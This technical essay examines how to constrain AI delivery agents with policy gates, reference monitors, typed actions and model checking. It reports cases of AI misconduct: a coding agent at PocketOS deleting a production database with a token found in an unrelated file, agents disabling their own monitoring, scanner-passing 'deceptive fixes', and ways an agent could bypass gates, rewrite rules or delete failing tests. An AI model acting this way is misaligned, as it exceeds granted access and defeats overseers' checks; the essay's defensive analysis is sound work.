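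AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of a policy rewrite that changed who had access. A photo-sharing service let users see their own photos and any public image file. A developer split this rule into two permits and a separate `forbid` for private files. The new version stopped users from seeing their own private photos, because `forbid` overrides the permit for owners. This error is easy to miss when reading the policy, but the analysis reported that the new version was less permissive.

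Cedar can't express that an action must happen, so the shop can't directly check that no request is both required and forbidden. For R4, it could instead write a second policy that permits only the rollbacks R4 requires, those of a failed canary, and use the solver to check whether the real policy allows everything the second one allows. With the evening freeze in place, the real policy fails this check, and the solver returns a rollback at 18:00 as the counterexample. The shop would probably exempt rollbacks from the freeze. The solver could then prove that the agent is allowed to roll back a failed canary, but not that it will do so.

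In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved in Lean that five such analyses for a service at AWS are sound and complete. When an analysis reports that a property holds, the property holds for every well-formed request, and any counterexample it reports is real. Two of the analyses check whether a set of rules denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two sets of rules, checking whether one allows every request the other allows, whether both allow exactly the same requests, and whether they allow no requests in common. A demonstration tool using these methods found possible mistakes in three of eight published example applications, such as rules that had no effect because another rule already covered the same requests.

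These guarantees assume that the solver is correct. They also assume "well-formed" data, which must contain every object that the rules or the request refer to. A live system's data might not meet this requirement, and Torlak notes that nearly all interesting properties fail without it.

Cedar's developers have also proved properties of the engine, including that a satisfied `forbid` always wins, that no request succeeds without a permit, and that the engine can skip irrelevant rules without changing the answer (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean. The production engine is a separate program written in Rust, which the developers compare with the model on large numbers of random inputs. AWS therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it promises in its announcement that analysis results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production",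 because the match between the model and the production engine has been tested extensively but not proved.

### Translating prose with language models

Writing rules by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a method that uses language models for most of the work. A program first derives a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools. A language model then drafts rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy document. Cedar's software checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and it returns any errors to the model for up to three more attempts. In separate calls, a language model compares the draft with the prose and scores it against a rubric. The cycle repeats until the draft is good enough.

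Mondl and colleagues tested the automatic translation on a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the policy for an earlier project and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues applied the translated rules to recorded runs of the agents, including 300 runs on ordinary tasks in which the hand-coded checks had left no violations of those 23 rules. The translated rules blocked 167 of these 300 runs, which Mondl and colleagues take as evidence that the automatic translation covers more of the policy.

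The figures don't fully support that claim. The agent tried to write to a medical record in 86 of the 300 runs, and the generated rules blocked the attempt in 85. A single rule forbidding all writing would have blocked all 86. The experiment measured coverage but didn't test whether an agent could still do its job, so it can't distinguish correct refusals from needless ones. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 88 rules the translation captured. An index in the published code lists 16 numbered clauses from the policy, which has 56 bullet points according to the same file. Of the 29 rules that blocked anything, 14 came from the earlier project's source code rather than the policy's text.

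In the published code, four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames its clinical reasoning. Mondl and colleagues removed clauses that would have needed another model's judgement, and they would have removed R6 for the same reason. The Cedar rules check some other clauses only by proxy. For example, one of the hand-coded checks looked up whether a patient exists in the database. The replay had no database, so the Cedar version checks whether the agent retrieved that patient's record earlier in the run.

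Part of the policy's meaning also depends on code outside the Cedar rules. One rule blocks a write if the field `pending_write_confirmed` is false. Another program sets that field after reading the conversation, and analysing the Cedar rule can't show whether that program recognises confirmations correctly. Cedar doesn't store past requests, so any rule about the order of events needs either a field like this, set by another program, or a monitor.

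Checking whether a translation is faithful is difficult. Cedar's checks will pass a rule that is valid but wrong, and a language model that reviews the draft may misread the policy in the same way as the model that wrote the draft. NASA's requirements tool FRET avoids language models for this step. Its users write in a restricted form of English, in which R4 would become "When canaryFailed the pipeline shall within 10 minutes satisfy rolledBack". The tool identifies the form of the sentence, retrieves a formula prepared for that form and fills in the names. It also displays what the sentence now means, so that the author can object if the meaning is wrong.

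Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extended the tool to 560 sentence forms. They tested the new formulas on randomly generated models and compared each result with the answer a separate program derived from the sentence form. The forms have fixed meanings, which make distinctions that ordinary prose blurs. "When" applies at the moment a condition becomes true, while "whenever" applies at every moment it remains true. A sentence without a time limit means "eventually", so without its 10-minute limit, R4 would be satisfied even if the rollback happened a year later.

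This gives good reason to trust the translation from restricted English to logic. A person still has to translate the organisation's own prose into restricted English, and concrete cases are probably the best check on that step. If a model produces two readings of R1, one covering all critical vulnerabilities and the other only those the program can reach, the solver can find a build that one reading allows and the other blocks. An engineer who doesn't know Cedar can then decide whether that build should have been released.

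### What instructions leave unsaid

An organisation also tells its agents what to do, usually in prompts much shorter than any policy. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied what happens when such a prompt is incomplete. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, appeared in July 2026 and contains 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a test release or increasing a canary's traffic. Each family has one correct action, and the prompts vary in three ways:

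- **Intent**, at four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague request.
- **Target**, at four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, at two levels, according to whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or production system.

This makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts per family, or 2,208 in all. A program compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task needed. Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and software. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the open tool OpenCode, and also ran Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex.

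The headline result needs care. The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but the body of the paper applies the same figures only to runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results agree with the body. Codex completed the task safely in 15.5% of all runs and crossed a boundary in 32.6%, so it acted in 48.1%, and 32.6 divided by 48.1 is 67.8%. Over all runs, the five combinations crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3%. (The column for runs that accomplished nothing doesn't fit with the others, since it brings the total for each combination above 100%.)

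Unclear targets reduced safety the most. When the prompt named the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level. Agents acted almost as often when an operation could cause far-reaching harm (64.0%) as when the possible harm was contained (65.5%). Haiku in Claude Code asked for clarification in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 did so in 1.7%.

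Ji and colleagues turned off all confirmation prompts and ran the tasks in simplified environments, so they present the rates as stress-test results rather than a forecast of incidents. Two of the three models are also small variants, and stronger models may guess less.

The three kinds of gap correspond to the action, the resource and the context in a Cedar request. But the agent fills the gaps before the request reaches the gate. If a person tells the agent to "roll back the old one", the gate receives a complete request to roll back one named build, which the policy may well permit. To catch a wrong guess, the gate would need a separate record of which build the person meant.

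An agent made a guess of this kind at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and it sent a single deletion request. This deleted the production data on the volume, along with its backups.

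When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted its standing rule never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Crane and the agent both treat the deletion as a violation of that rule. Read literally, the rule didn't cover the deletion, because Git manages versions of source code and the agent had called a hosting company's interface. A `forbid` rule that translated the sentence word for word would not have applied either. Whoever wrote the sentence surely wanted to prevent deletions like this too, but covered only the commands they had thought of.

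As Futurism points out, Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's explanation of its own actions, which is weak evidence of why it took them. The deletion request is better supported, since Railway published the same command. Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. In its reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), Railway listed narrower tokens that already existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data.

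### Refusing whatever the policy does not mention

A defender of gates can answer that a policy doesn't have to foresee every mistake if the gate blocks every action that no rule permits. A gap in the policy then causes a delay instead of harm. If PocketOS had put such a gate in front of Railway and permitted its agent only to manage domains, the gate would have blocked the deletion without any rule about databases, and the mismatched credential would have caused a delay of a few minutes.

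Refusing by default works well for actions that are rarely urgent and hard to reverse, but the organisation has to actually set that default, and one line in a Cedar policy can undo the engine's own. Mondl and colleagues published rules that first permit anyone to take any action on anything, then list prohibitions. Their system blocks all actions if the policy engine fails, but the general permit allows anything the prohibitions overlook. It also allows a write to a medical record if the calling program leaves out the session data, because the rule about confirmation applies only when those data are present.

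Delay can also be harmful, as with the blocked fix for double charges. A gate that blocks a rollback because nobody thought to permit it keeps a failed canary in service and causes a breach of R4. The shop can write broad permits for rollbacks in advance, but it then has to foresee the urgent cases. This is easier than foreseeing every mistake, though not trivial.

Rules that are too narrow also refuse so often that developers switch the protection off entirely, Mondl and colleagues warn from field testing. Sending each refusal to a person avoids this only if the person reads the request. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but an engineer who has approved the last fifty is likely to approve the next one too, even if it is a deletion.

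## Checking each action before it takes effect

A policy that refuses by default does not protect production if the agent can change production without sending the policy engine a request. The argument for a check around the agent assumes that the agent can't do this. In computer security, a check that no program can avoid or alter has been called a reference monitor since 1972.

### The reference monitor

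The term *reference monitor* comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a US Air Force study of computers shared by people with different security clearances. Anderson was most concerned that a legitimate user would write a program to take control of the machine. The study proposed a reference monitor to compare every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. The monitor has to run on every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the requirement to check every access *complete mediation*.

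These conditions depend on one another. Anderson argues that any program that skips the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamper-proof and small. The hardware running a Honeywell operating system of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but lifted the limit whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large for anyone to analyse completely.

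The same reasoning applies to a release pipeline. An old script that can still deploy without passing through the gate is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. This is true even if the agent isn't hostile, because it could run the script by mistake.

### One promotion through a gate

Suppose the shop's agent wants to promote a payments build whose digest begins with 7c1e. With a gate that meets Anderson's conditions, the request goes through five steps:

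1. The agent sends a proposal that names the action, the service and the full digest. It can add its reasons, which the gate stores but doesn't use.
2. The gate looks up the facts. It fetches the scan report for that digest, the error rates of the canary and the old version, and any approvals, all from systems the agent can't write to.
3. The policy engine evaluates the rules. The scan lists no critical vulnerabilities, so R1 holds. The canary fails on 0.9% of requests and the old version on 0.5%, well within the 2-point limit in R2. The build leaves the database's tables alone, so R3 doesn't apply.
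4. The gate returns its verdict, here "allow".
5. An executor, a small program behind the gate, installs the build with exactly that digest, using a credential that the agent never receives.

If the gate only answered "allow" and left the deployment to the agent, the agent would need the credential and could deploy after a refusal or install a different build after an approval. Naming the build by its digest avoids relying on the label "latest", which can later point to a different build.

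### Paths around the gate

Complete mediation fails if the agent has any way to reach production that bypasses the gate. Many agents have a shell, a general-purpose command line, to read logs and run tests. If the shell runs on a machine that also stores the executor's credential, any command can use that credential without sending a request to the gate. Putting a gate in front of the shell offers limited protection, because a command can start any program, including a script the agent has just written, and the gate would have to determine what that script will do.

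A second credential has the same effect, as PocketOS found when its agent came across a token in an unrelated file, and so does a direct call to the cloud provider. Suppose the shop lets the agent's cloud account add servers when traffic rises, and the same permission covers replacing the program on those servers. The agent can then install a build without using the pipeline. Some paths don't look like deployments. For example, if an automatic process installs whatever version a configuration file names, anyone who can edit the file can promote a build.

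The most reliable remedy is to enforce the restriction where the change happens. If the cloud provider accepts changes to the payments service only from the executor's account, the agent can't use a shell or a stray token to change the service unless it also obtains that account's credential. The shop would probably keep an emergency account for engineers, which would then be part of the trusted base.

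Research on gates often assumes that agents can't bypass them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, present a gate for agents that read untrusted text, and they assume that no action can have an outside effect without passing it. This is true in a benchmark because the agent has only the tools that the benchmark supplies. A company, however, has to list every account that can change production and remove the permissions that nobody needs. Testing alone won't establish that the gate can't be bypassed. Anderson pointed out that when a team hired to break into a computer system fails, the security of the system is still unknown.

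ActGov also does not fully meet the condition that the check be small enough to analyse. Ordinary code applies its rules, but a language model supplies some of the facts they depend on, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted web page. By Anderson's standard, that model is part of the check, and nobody can analyse it completely.

### Narrowing what the agent can request

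Anderson thought the machines of 1972 could support one kind of shared system. Its users could query a database but not write programs, so the check had to cover only the queries. Agent designers can impose a similar restriction by replacing the shell with *typed actions*. A typed action has a fixed name, such as "promote", and fixed fields, such as a service and a build digest. A program can check every field before the action runs.

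Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, applied this idea in April to agents that repair microservices, applications made of many small services that call one another. Even a restart can do damage in such a system. In records from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and at most 177. Bindschaedler's agents can request only seven actions:

- restart a service
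- drain traffic away from it
- restore that traffic
- cut off a failing dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- change the number of running copies
- roll back a configuration

One language-model agent diagnoses the fault, another writes a plan and a third reviews it. A small conventional program checks the plan before carrying it out, confirming that the targets belong to the group of services involved in the fault and that no other repair is using them. Each action comes with a method for retrying, reversing or compensating for it. The program blocks irreversible actions unless an operator authorises them separately. If it rejects a plan, it returns the reason, and the planning agent can try up to three times.

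Bindschaedler injected faults into a demonstration social network with ten services. An action counted as harmful if it worsened response times or error rates by more than 10% for over 30 seconds. A separate simulation estimated harm on service networks modelled on Alibaba's.

| What the agent could use | Harm in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harm in the live application |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted command-line tools | 77% | 90% of 30 incidents |
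| Typed actions | 24% | None in 30 |
| Typed actions and a reviewing agent | 4% | None in 50 |

Another live test covered five types of fault, from failed services to slow disks, with 20 incidents each. The typed system caused no harm in any of the 100 incidents. This is strong evidence that typed actions help, although the result is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 3.6%. The application also handled only about 30 requests a second.

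In the simulation, typed actions alone still led to harm in 24% of incidents, though this probably overstates the harm because the simulation assumes the worst about how damage spreads. A permitted action can still be the wrong one, such as restarting a busy service. Adding a reviewing agent reduced the figure to 4%, but that agent is another language model, so no proof about the gate would cover it.

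The restrictions also have drawbacks. Agents can't make destructive database changes, and before they can switch to a backup database or clear a cache, the organisation has to define a new action, including how to reverse it or compensate for it. The models take about 13 seconds to decide, which lengthened recovery from about 10 seconds to 23 for services that restart themselves quickly. The design also doesn't defend against planted instructions or falsified measurements, so it assumes a more benign agent than Anderson's malicious user.

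Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, published an even narrower design in July. It works on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services across a group of machines, called a cluster. The planner, which can be a fixed set of rules or a language model, chooses from four actions:

| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Add copies of a service | One copy |
| Raise a service's processor allowance | A tenth of a processor |
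| Evict copies of a service from a crowded machine | One copy |
| Return a service to its earlier version | No added capacity |

In ARBITER, a validator checks the action, its target and its size. Further gates check current conditions, such as resource quotas, maintenance hours and the number of repairs already under way. The executor, which alone has authority to alter the cluster, makes the change only after these checks pass. After adding a copy or raising the processor allowance, the executor watches the service and restores the previous state if too few copies stay ready. The other two actions have no automatic reversal.

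In ten live runs with a faulty release, ARBITER chose the rollback every time and finished in about 80 seconds, well within R4's 10 minutes. Kubernetes' standard tool for adding capacity either made more copies of the faulty version or did nothing. ARBITER made these ten decisions using fixed rules, but three Claude models chose the same rollback when Habibi and Leon-Garcia gave them the saved evidence. The models did better in a case the rules didn't cover, where another program was overloading the machine. Under the rules, ARBITER gave the affected service more processor time, while all three models moved a copy of it off that machine.

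The validator allowed 77 of 78 recorded model outputs and refused one that asked for three extra copies. It also rejected all 11 deliberately bad inputs, which included an unknown action, a request for 99 copies and malformed data. These results show that the limits work on requests that reach the validator, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could avoid it, because all 11 bad inputs went through it. Every plan also needed approval, but the test software approved each valid plan automatically, so the experiments don't show what a human approver would add.

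One of ARBITER's checks falls short of complete mediation. It stops the agent from scaling up the wrong service when the evidence points to a slow service deeper in the system. The check runs in the software that calls the model, before the plan reaches the controller, so a plan submitted by another route would bypass it.

ARBITER's small set of actions makes the agent much less flexible. For example, the agent can't send a tenth of the traffic to a new version or repair a bug. The limits also apply to each action separately, so ten permitted additions could still add ten copies unless a quota or a monitor that tracks earlier actions stops them.

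Limiting the agent to typed actions would stop it from using the shell on the payments service, but the shop still needs "promote" to be one of those actions. A correctly formed promotion can stop payments as completely as any shell command, so R1, R2 and R3 have to apply to it as well.

### When a refusal helps the agent

Gates usually make an agent less useful. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, ActGov cut the rate of successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 76.7% to 60.0%. When they used rules developed for a different set of tasks, that share fell to 10.0%.

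*Reason Less, Verify More*, published in July 2026, reports the opposite effect on an airline-booking benchmark. The booking tools carried out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbade it. In 78% of the failures, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. The researchers added four gates, short programs that read the database before each change and block the change if it breaks a rule. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a repeat with 750 new runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

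A gate can raise an agent's success rate because a forbidden change often ruins the task. Once the agent cancels a booking it should have kept, the final database is wrong whatever the agent does next. If the gate refuses the cancellation, the booking stays intact and the agent is told why, so it can try something else. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the explanation.

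Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its refusals were correct, compared with only 2 of the 42 refusals by the gate for baggage changes. Both gates were deterministic, so the baggage gate would make the same mistakes every time.

The gates did not help with retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden requests. Success there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, though a bug in one gate did block valid second attempts. On another benchmark, a gate never refused anything because the agents' mistakes were not the kind it checked for. Even on the airline tasks, agents did not always recover from a refusal, and in one task the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five attempts. The researchers also wrote the gates with the test tasks in view, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could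 be smaller.

A deployment tool that installs any build the agent names has the same weakness as the airline's booking tools, and a gate could improve its results in the same way. If the release platform already refuses builds without a clean scan, a second check for R1 adds little and could introduce bugs.

### Who may change the rules

R5 says that the agent may not change the rules, gates or monitors. Without it, the other clauses lose their force even if the gate never makes a mistake. The theorem by David and colleagues shows that every executed action satisfies the rules that the gate applies. If those rules can change during a run, write v(k) for the version in force when action eₖ takes effect. The guarantee is then:

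for every k from 1 to n: Permittedᵥ₍ₖ₎(eₖ, e₁ … eₖ₋₁)

An agent that can choose which version of the rules applies can make almost any action comply. It could raise the limit in R2 from 2 points to 50, promote a failing canary, and then restore the old limit. The promotion would satisfy the rules in force at the time, and an auditor who read only the gate's verdicts would find no violation. The agent could also defeat R1 by removing the scan and the rule that requires it, R3 by adding itself to the list of approvers, and R4 by turning off the monitor that detects failed canaries.

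Permission to edit the pipeline's definition can be as powerful as a shell with access to production, although it may look like a minor configuration right. The definition is a list of commands that the pipeline runs with its own credentials. If those credentials can change production, an agent that can edit the list can change production too.

None of this requires an agent that wants to escape control. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one of them ran on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says this model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more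 than 54,000 coding tasks. Better models may make such actions rarer, but R5 shouldn't depend on how a model interprets its instructions.

The shop can enforce R5 by giving the control plane a separate owner. A platform team keeps the rules, the gate's code, the monitors and the pipeline definitions in a repository that the agent's account can't write to. The gate loads only versions that this team has approved, and the agent can't change its own permissions. The agent can still suggest changes in a pull request. If the request changes a Cedar rule, the reviewer can use a solver to check whether the new version allows anything that the old one refused. In a similar procedure from Zhang and colleagues, a language model drafts the rules, a solver checks them, administrators review them, and the system freezes them before the agent starts work.

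Separate ownership slows changes to a gate's rules, which matters when the gate is as inaccurate as the one for baggage. Engineers who can't get a faulty rule fixed quickly will look for a way around it. The owners therefore need a fast procedure for fixing rules as well as a strict one for approval.

Many organisations may not yet manage even the files that set an agent's instructions and permissions. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 such files from public GitHub repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, compared with 33% of files that define GitHub's automated workflows. Madatha, who works for an IT company and proposes a tool for managing these files, calls the comparison indicative because the program that looked for limits was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases. An organisation may also set limits elsewhere,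 such as on the agent's account, but a limit that exists only in a file the agent can edit does not satisfy R5.

It is harder to decide who should control the tests. If the pipeline promotes a build only when its tests pass, an agent can weaken that check by deleting a failing test. But a coding agent routinely has to edit tests, because new features need new ones. The shop could let the agent edit most tests and have the platform team own a smaller set that every payments build must pass, covering requirements such as charging a customer only once.

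The platform team can still change everything, so it belongs to the trusted base. Anderson accepted the same consequence in 1972 and wanted everyone who designed or maintained the secure system to hold a clearance. Today, the platform team may use coding agents too. If one of those agents can merge its own change to the gate, it has the power that the shop withheld from the release agent under R5.

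## Proving properties of plans and pipelines in advance

A gate with correct verdicts can still fail because of timing. The argument for a check around the agent therefore depends on the delivery process keeping its invariants under every order of events. Model checking can test this by trying every order on a simplified description of the pipeline.

### A pipeline small enough to check completely

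Suppose a simplified version of the shop's pipeline keeps track of three facts: which build the label "latest" points to, whether a clean scan is on file, and which build is live. At the start, an old build d0 is live, "latest" points to d1, and no scan is on file. Build d1 has no critical vulnerabilities, but d2, which an engineer is about to add, has one. Three things can happen:

- Push: the engineer adds d2, and "latest" now points to it.
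- Scan: the scanner examines "latest" and replaces the result on file.
- Promote: if the result on file is clean, the pipeline installs "latest".

The invariant, taken from R1, is that d2 is never live.

The model checker doesn't simulate a language model. It replaces the agent with a process that can request a scan or a promotion at any moment, any number of times, or do nothing. From the starting state, the checker applies each available action, notes every new combination of facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Here it finds nine combinations, and d2 is live in two of them. This is the shortest route to the violation:

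| Step | Action | "Latest" | Clean scan on file | Live build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | d1 | No | d0 |
| 1 | Scan | d1 | Yes | d0 |
| 2 | Push | d2 | Yes | d0 |
| 3 | Promote | d2 | Yes | d2 |

Nobody misbehaves in this trace, and the agent scans before it promotes. Analyzing the policy alone would not reveal the fault, because the analysis examines one request at a time, and the request at step 3 satisfies the rule that a clean scan must be on file.

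Binding each scan to a build digest, as the shop's full gate does, fixes this. The gate looks up the scan filed under the digest that the agent names, and the pipeline installs exactly that build, regardless of which build "latest" points to. When the checker runs again, it still finds nine combinations, but d2 is not live in any of them. After steps 1 and 2, a request for d2 fails because d2 has no clean scan of its own, while a request for d1 installs d1.

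Comparing digests at the gate isn't enough if the pipeline still installs "latest". Model checking finds this flaw only if the description splits promotion into two steps, a check and an installation. Then the gate can approve d1, the engineer can push d2, and the pipeline can install d2. If the description treats promotion as a single step, no push can happen between the check and the installation, so the faulty design passes.

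A short proof by induction extends the result for the full fix from two builds to any number. The statement to prove is that every build that is live or waiting for installation has a clean scan under its own digest. It holds at the start if d0 has such a scan, and no action can make it false. A push doesn't affect live or waiting builds, and a scan only adds a result. The gate lets a build wait for installation only if it has a clean scan, and installation only makes a waiting build live.

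Like the theorem about the gate, this result holds for every language model the shop could use, so the shop doesn't have to repeat the proof when a vendor updates the model. The drawback is that the proof can't rely on the agent's good behavior, so a pipeline that is safe only because its agent always waits for tests to finish would fail the check.

The method also can't show that an unrestricted agent will ever do something useful, such as perform the rollback that R4 requires. Proofs that something eventually happens need assumptions about the processes that make it happen. *KUBEDIRECT* (2026) describes a modified version of Kubernetes. It uses TLA+, a language for describing systems to a model checker, to verify that the desired number of copies of a service will eventually run. The result assumes that the cluster's control programs repeatedly connect for long enough to exchange a full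 round of messages.

The small model of the shop's pipeline assumes that scan results never change, but a catalogue update between the check and the installation can reveal a critical vulnerability in d1. It also assumes that the scanner is right and that the agent has no other way into production. The real pipeline's code may not match the model.

Engineers can look for mismatches between the description and records of what the system did. In *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking*, Silaş and Crăciun (2026) do this for clusters that several teams share. Their tool replays a cluster's audit log against a TLA+ description and raises an alert when, for example, one team gains access to another's area. They point out that a successful replay doesn't prove the description or the system correct, because it covers only the recorded events. The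 replay also depends on the log listing events in the right order.

### Control programs that work against each other

Real delivery systems have far more than nine states. Kubernetes runs controllers, programs that each keep adjusting one part of a cluster towards a goal. The scheduler assigns copies of a service to machines, another controller changes the number of copies, and an optional one, the descheduler, removes copies from machines where they no longer belong. Their settings can conflict even when each is sensible on its own. In one reported failure, the descheduler kept evicting copies to spread them evenly, another controller kept replacing them, and the scheduler, whose settings gave priority to certain machines, kept putting the replacements back on the original machines.

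*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for finding such conflicts before a configuration goes live. It models six controllers and events such as machine failures, maintenance and changes in load. The SPIN model checker explores every possible order of controller actions and events, and checks for violations of properties the user selects, such as a minimum number of running copies.

The number of states grows so quickly that direct checks of clusters with 50 or fewer machines ran for over 10,000 seconds without finishing. Kivi therefore starts with the smallest useful cluster and adds machines and copies one at a time, on the hypothesis that a configuration that can fail in a large cluster can also fail in a small one. Three machines and six copies were enough to show the problem in each of eight cases based on real failures. Liu and colleagues doubled the limits for safety, to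 six machines of each type and six copies per machine. Most checks then took under 100 seconds, and all finished within 25 minutes.

Kivi found the right violation in all eight cases and reported none in the corrected versions. It also exposed two new faults in the descheduler's code. One made the descheduler consider placement rules separately, so it evicted copies even when no arrangement could satisfy all the rules together. The other made it count full machines as available. An earlier draft, *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023), reports that a maintainer had confirmed the fault with placement rules.

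In one of the eight cases, someone applied an updated configuration file that didn't state the number of copies, so Kubernetes fell back to its default of one. A delivery agent could easily make the same mistake. Kivi already treats a new configuration as an event that can happen at any time, so the same approach could cover an agent's edits without modelling the agent.

When Kivi finds no violation, however, that is evidence but not proof that none exists. Liu and colleagues used the same eight cases to choose the cluster sizes and to test the tool, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of failure. They acknowledge that some problems appear only at scale. For instance, the loss of one machine is obvious in a cluster of three but may go unnoticed in a cluster of fifty. The models are also much shorter than the real programs, with 783 lines for roughly 3,800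 lines of the scheduler's code, and they omit retries and error handling, so Kivi can miss faults there. *Garen* (2026) analysed 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers worked from inconsistent information, and found that many remain unresolved. Maintainers often rejected proposed fixes because the changes would break compatibility or slow the system down.

### What a Terraform change will do

A proof about the order of events doesn't show whether a particular change is safe. When an agent edits infrastructure files, the team needs to know what the edit will do to the real machines. Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, can work this out in advance by comparing the files with its record of what exists. It then produces a plan, which lists everything it would create, alter or delete.

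A small edit to the source can produce a destructive plan. Suppose the agent tidies the files by renaming the block that describes the payments database. An engineer reading the source sees one changed word, and a scanner finds a properly configured database before and after. But unless the files also record that the block has moved, Terraform treats the new name as a new database and plans to delete the existing one and create an empty one. A gate can easily enforce "no deletion of a database without approval" by checking the plan, but the source alone doesn't contain the facts needed to enforce that rule.

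Some values remain unknown until Terraform makes the change, such as an address that the cloud provider assigns. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) had to correct an existing benchmark's policies because they rejected sound configurations over such values. A production gate could send these cases to an engineer.

A plan, like a scan, can go out of date. An approval should cover one saved plan, identified by its fingerprint, and the pipeline should apply that plan instead of computing a new one. Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if the state Terraform has recorded for the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, but it may miss a change that somebody made by hand.

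### Repairs that satisfy a scanner

Organisations also use language models to repair faults that security scanners find in these files. It is tempting to accept a repair once the scanner stops complaining. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, tested how much that proves. They gave three older models a Terraform file and one finding from the scanner Checkov, and asked for a minimal fix in a single attempt. Each model produced 96 repairs, 28 for files with planted faults and 68 for files from public projects. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

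| Check on the repaired files | Repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| The targeted finding is gone | 83.3% |
| The scanner reports no findings of any kind | 10.4% |
| Terraform accepts the files as valid | 90.6% |
| Terraform can compute a plan | 39.6% |
| The plan can be compared with the one from before the repair | 38.5% |

The two sharpest drops make the repairs look worse than they were. Files from public projects often already had other findings, and the model had instructions to leave unrelated parts alone, so a minimal repair would rarely produce a clean scan. Many of those files also couldn't produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair, because their dependencies were missing.

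Among the repairs that reached the last check, human reviewers judged all 23 repairs of planted faults to be correct. However, they judged 10 of the 14 repairs to files from public projects to be "deceptive fixes", edits that remove the finding but leave the security problem in place. The counts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 9 and 8 out of 14. The term doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive. For example, a scanner might look for a firewall rule open to 0.0.0.0/0, the address range that covers the whole internet. An edit could replace that rule with two rules that each open half the internet, and the scanner would find nothing.

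Nine of the 10 deceptive fixes concerned the same Checkov rule, so 10 out of 14 should not be read as a general rate. When Alsaid and colleagues supplied the missing parts so that more files could produce a plan, the reviewers found no deceptive fixes among 31 further repairs. The combined rate is 10 out of 45, or 22%.

All ten deceptive fixes also produced valid plans. Computing a plan helps only if the gate checks the right property of it, and a rule that searches for a particular piece of text can miss the problem in the plan just as it can in the source. Alsaid and colleagues recommend comparing the permissions that would actually be in force before and after the repair. Where no program can decide whether a repair achieves its purpose, a person has to read it. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) observes that a check as hard as producing the answer amounts to human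 judgement.

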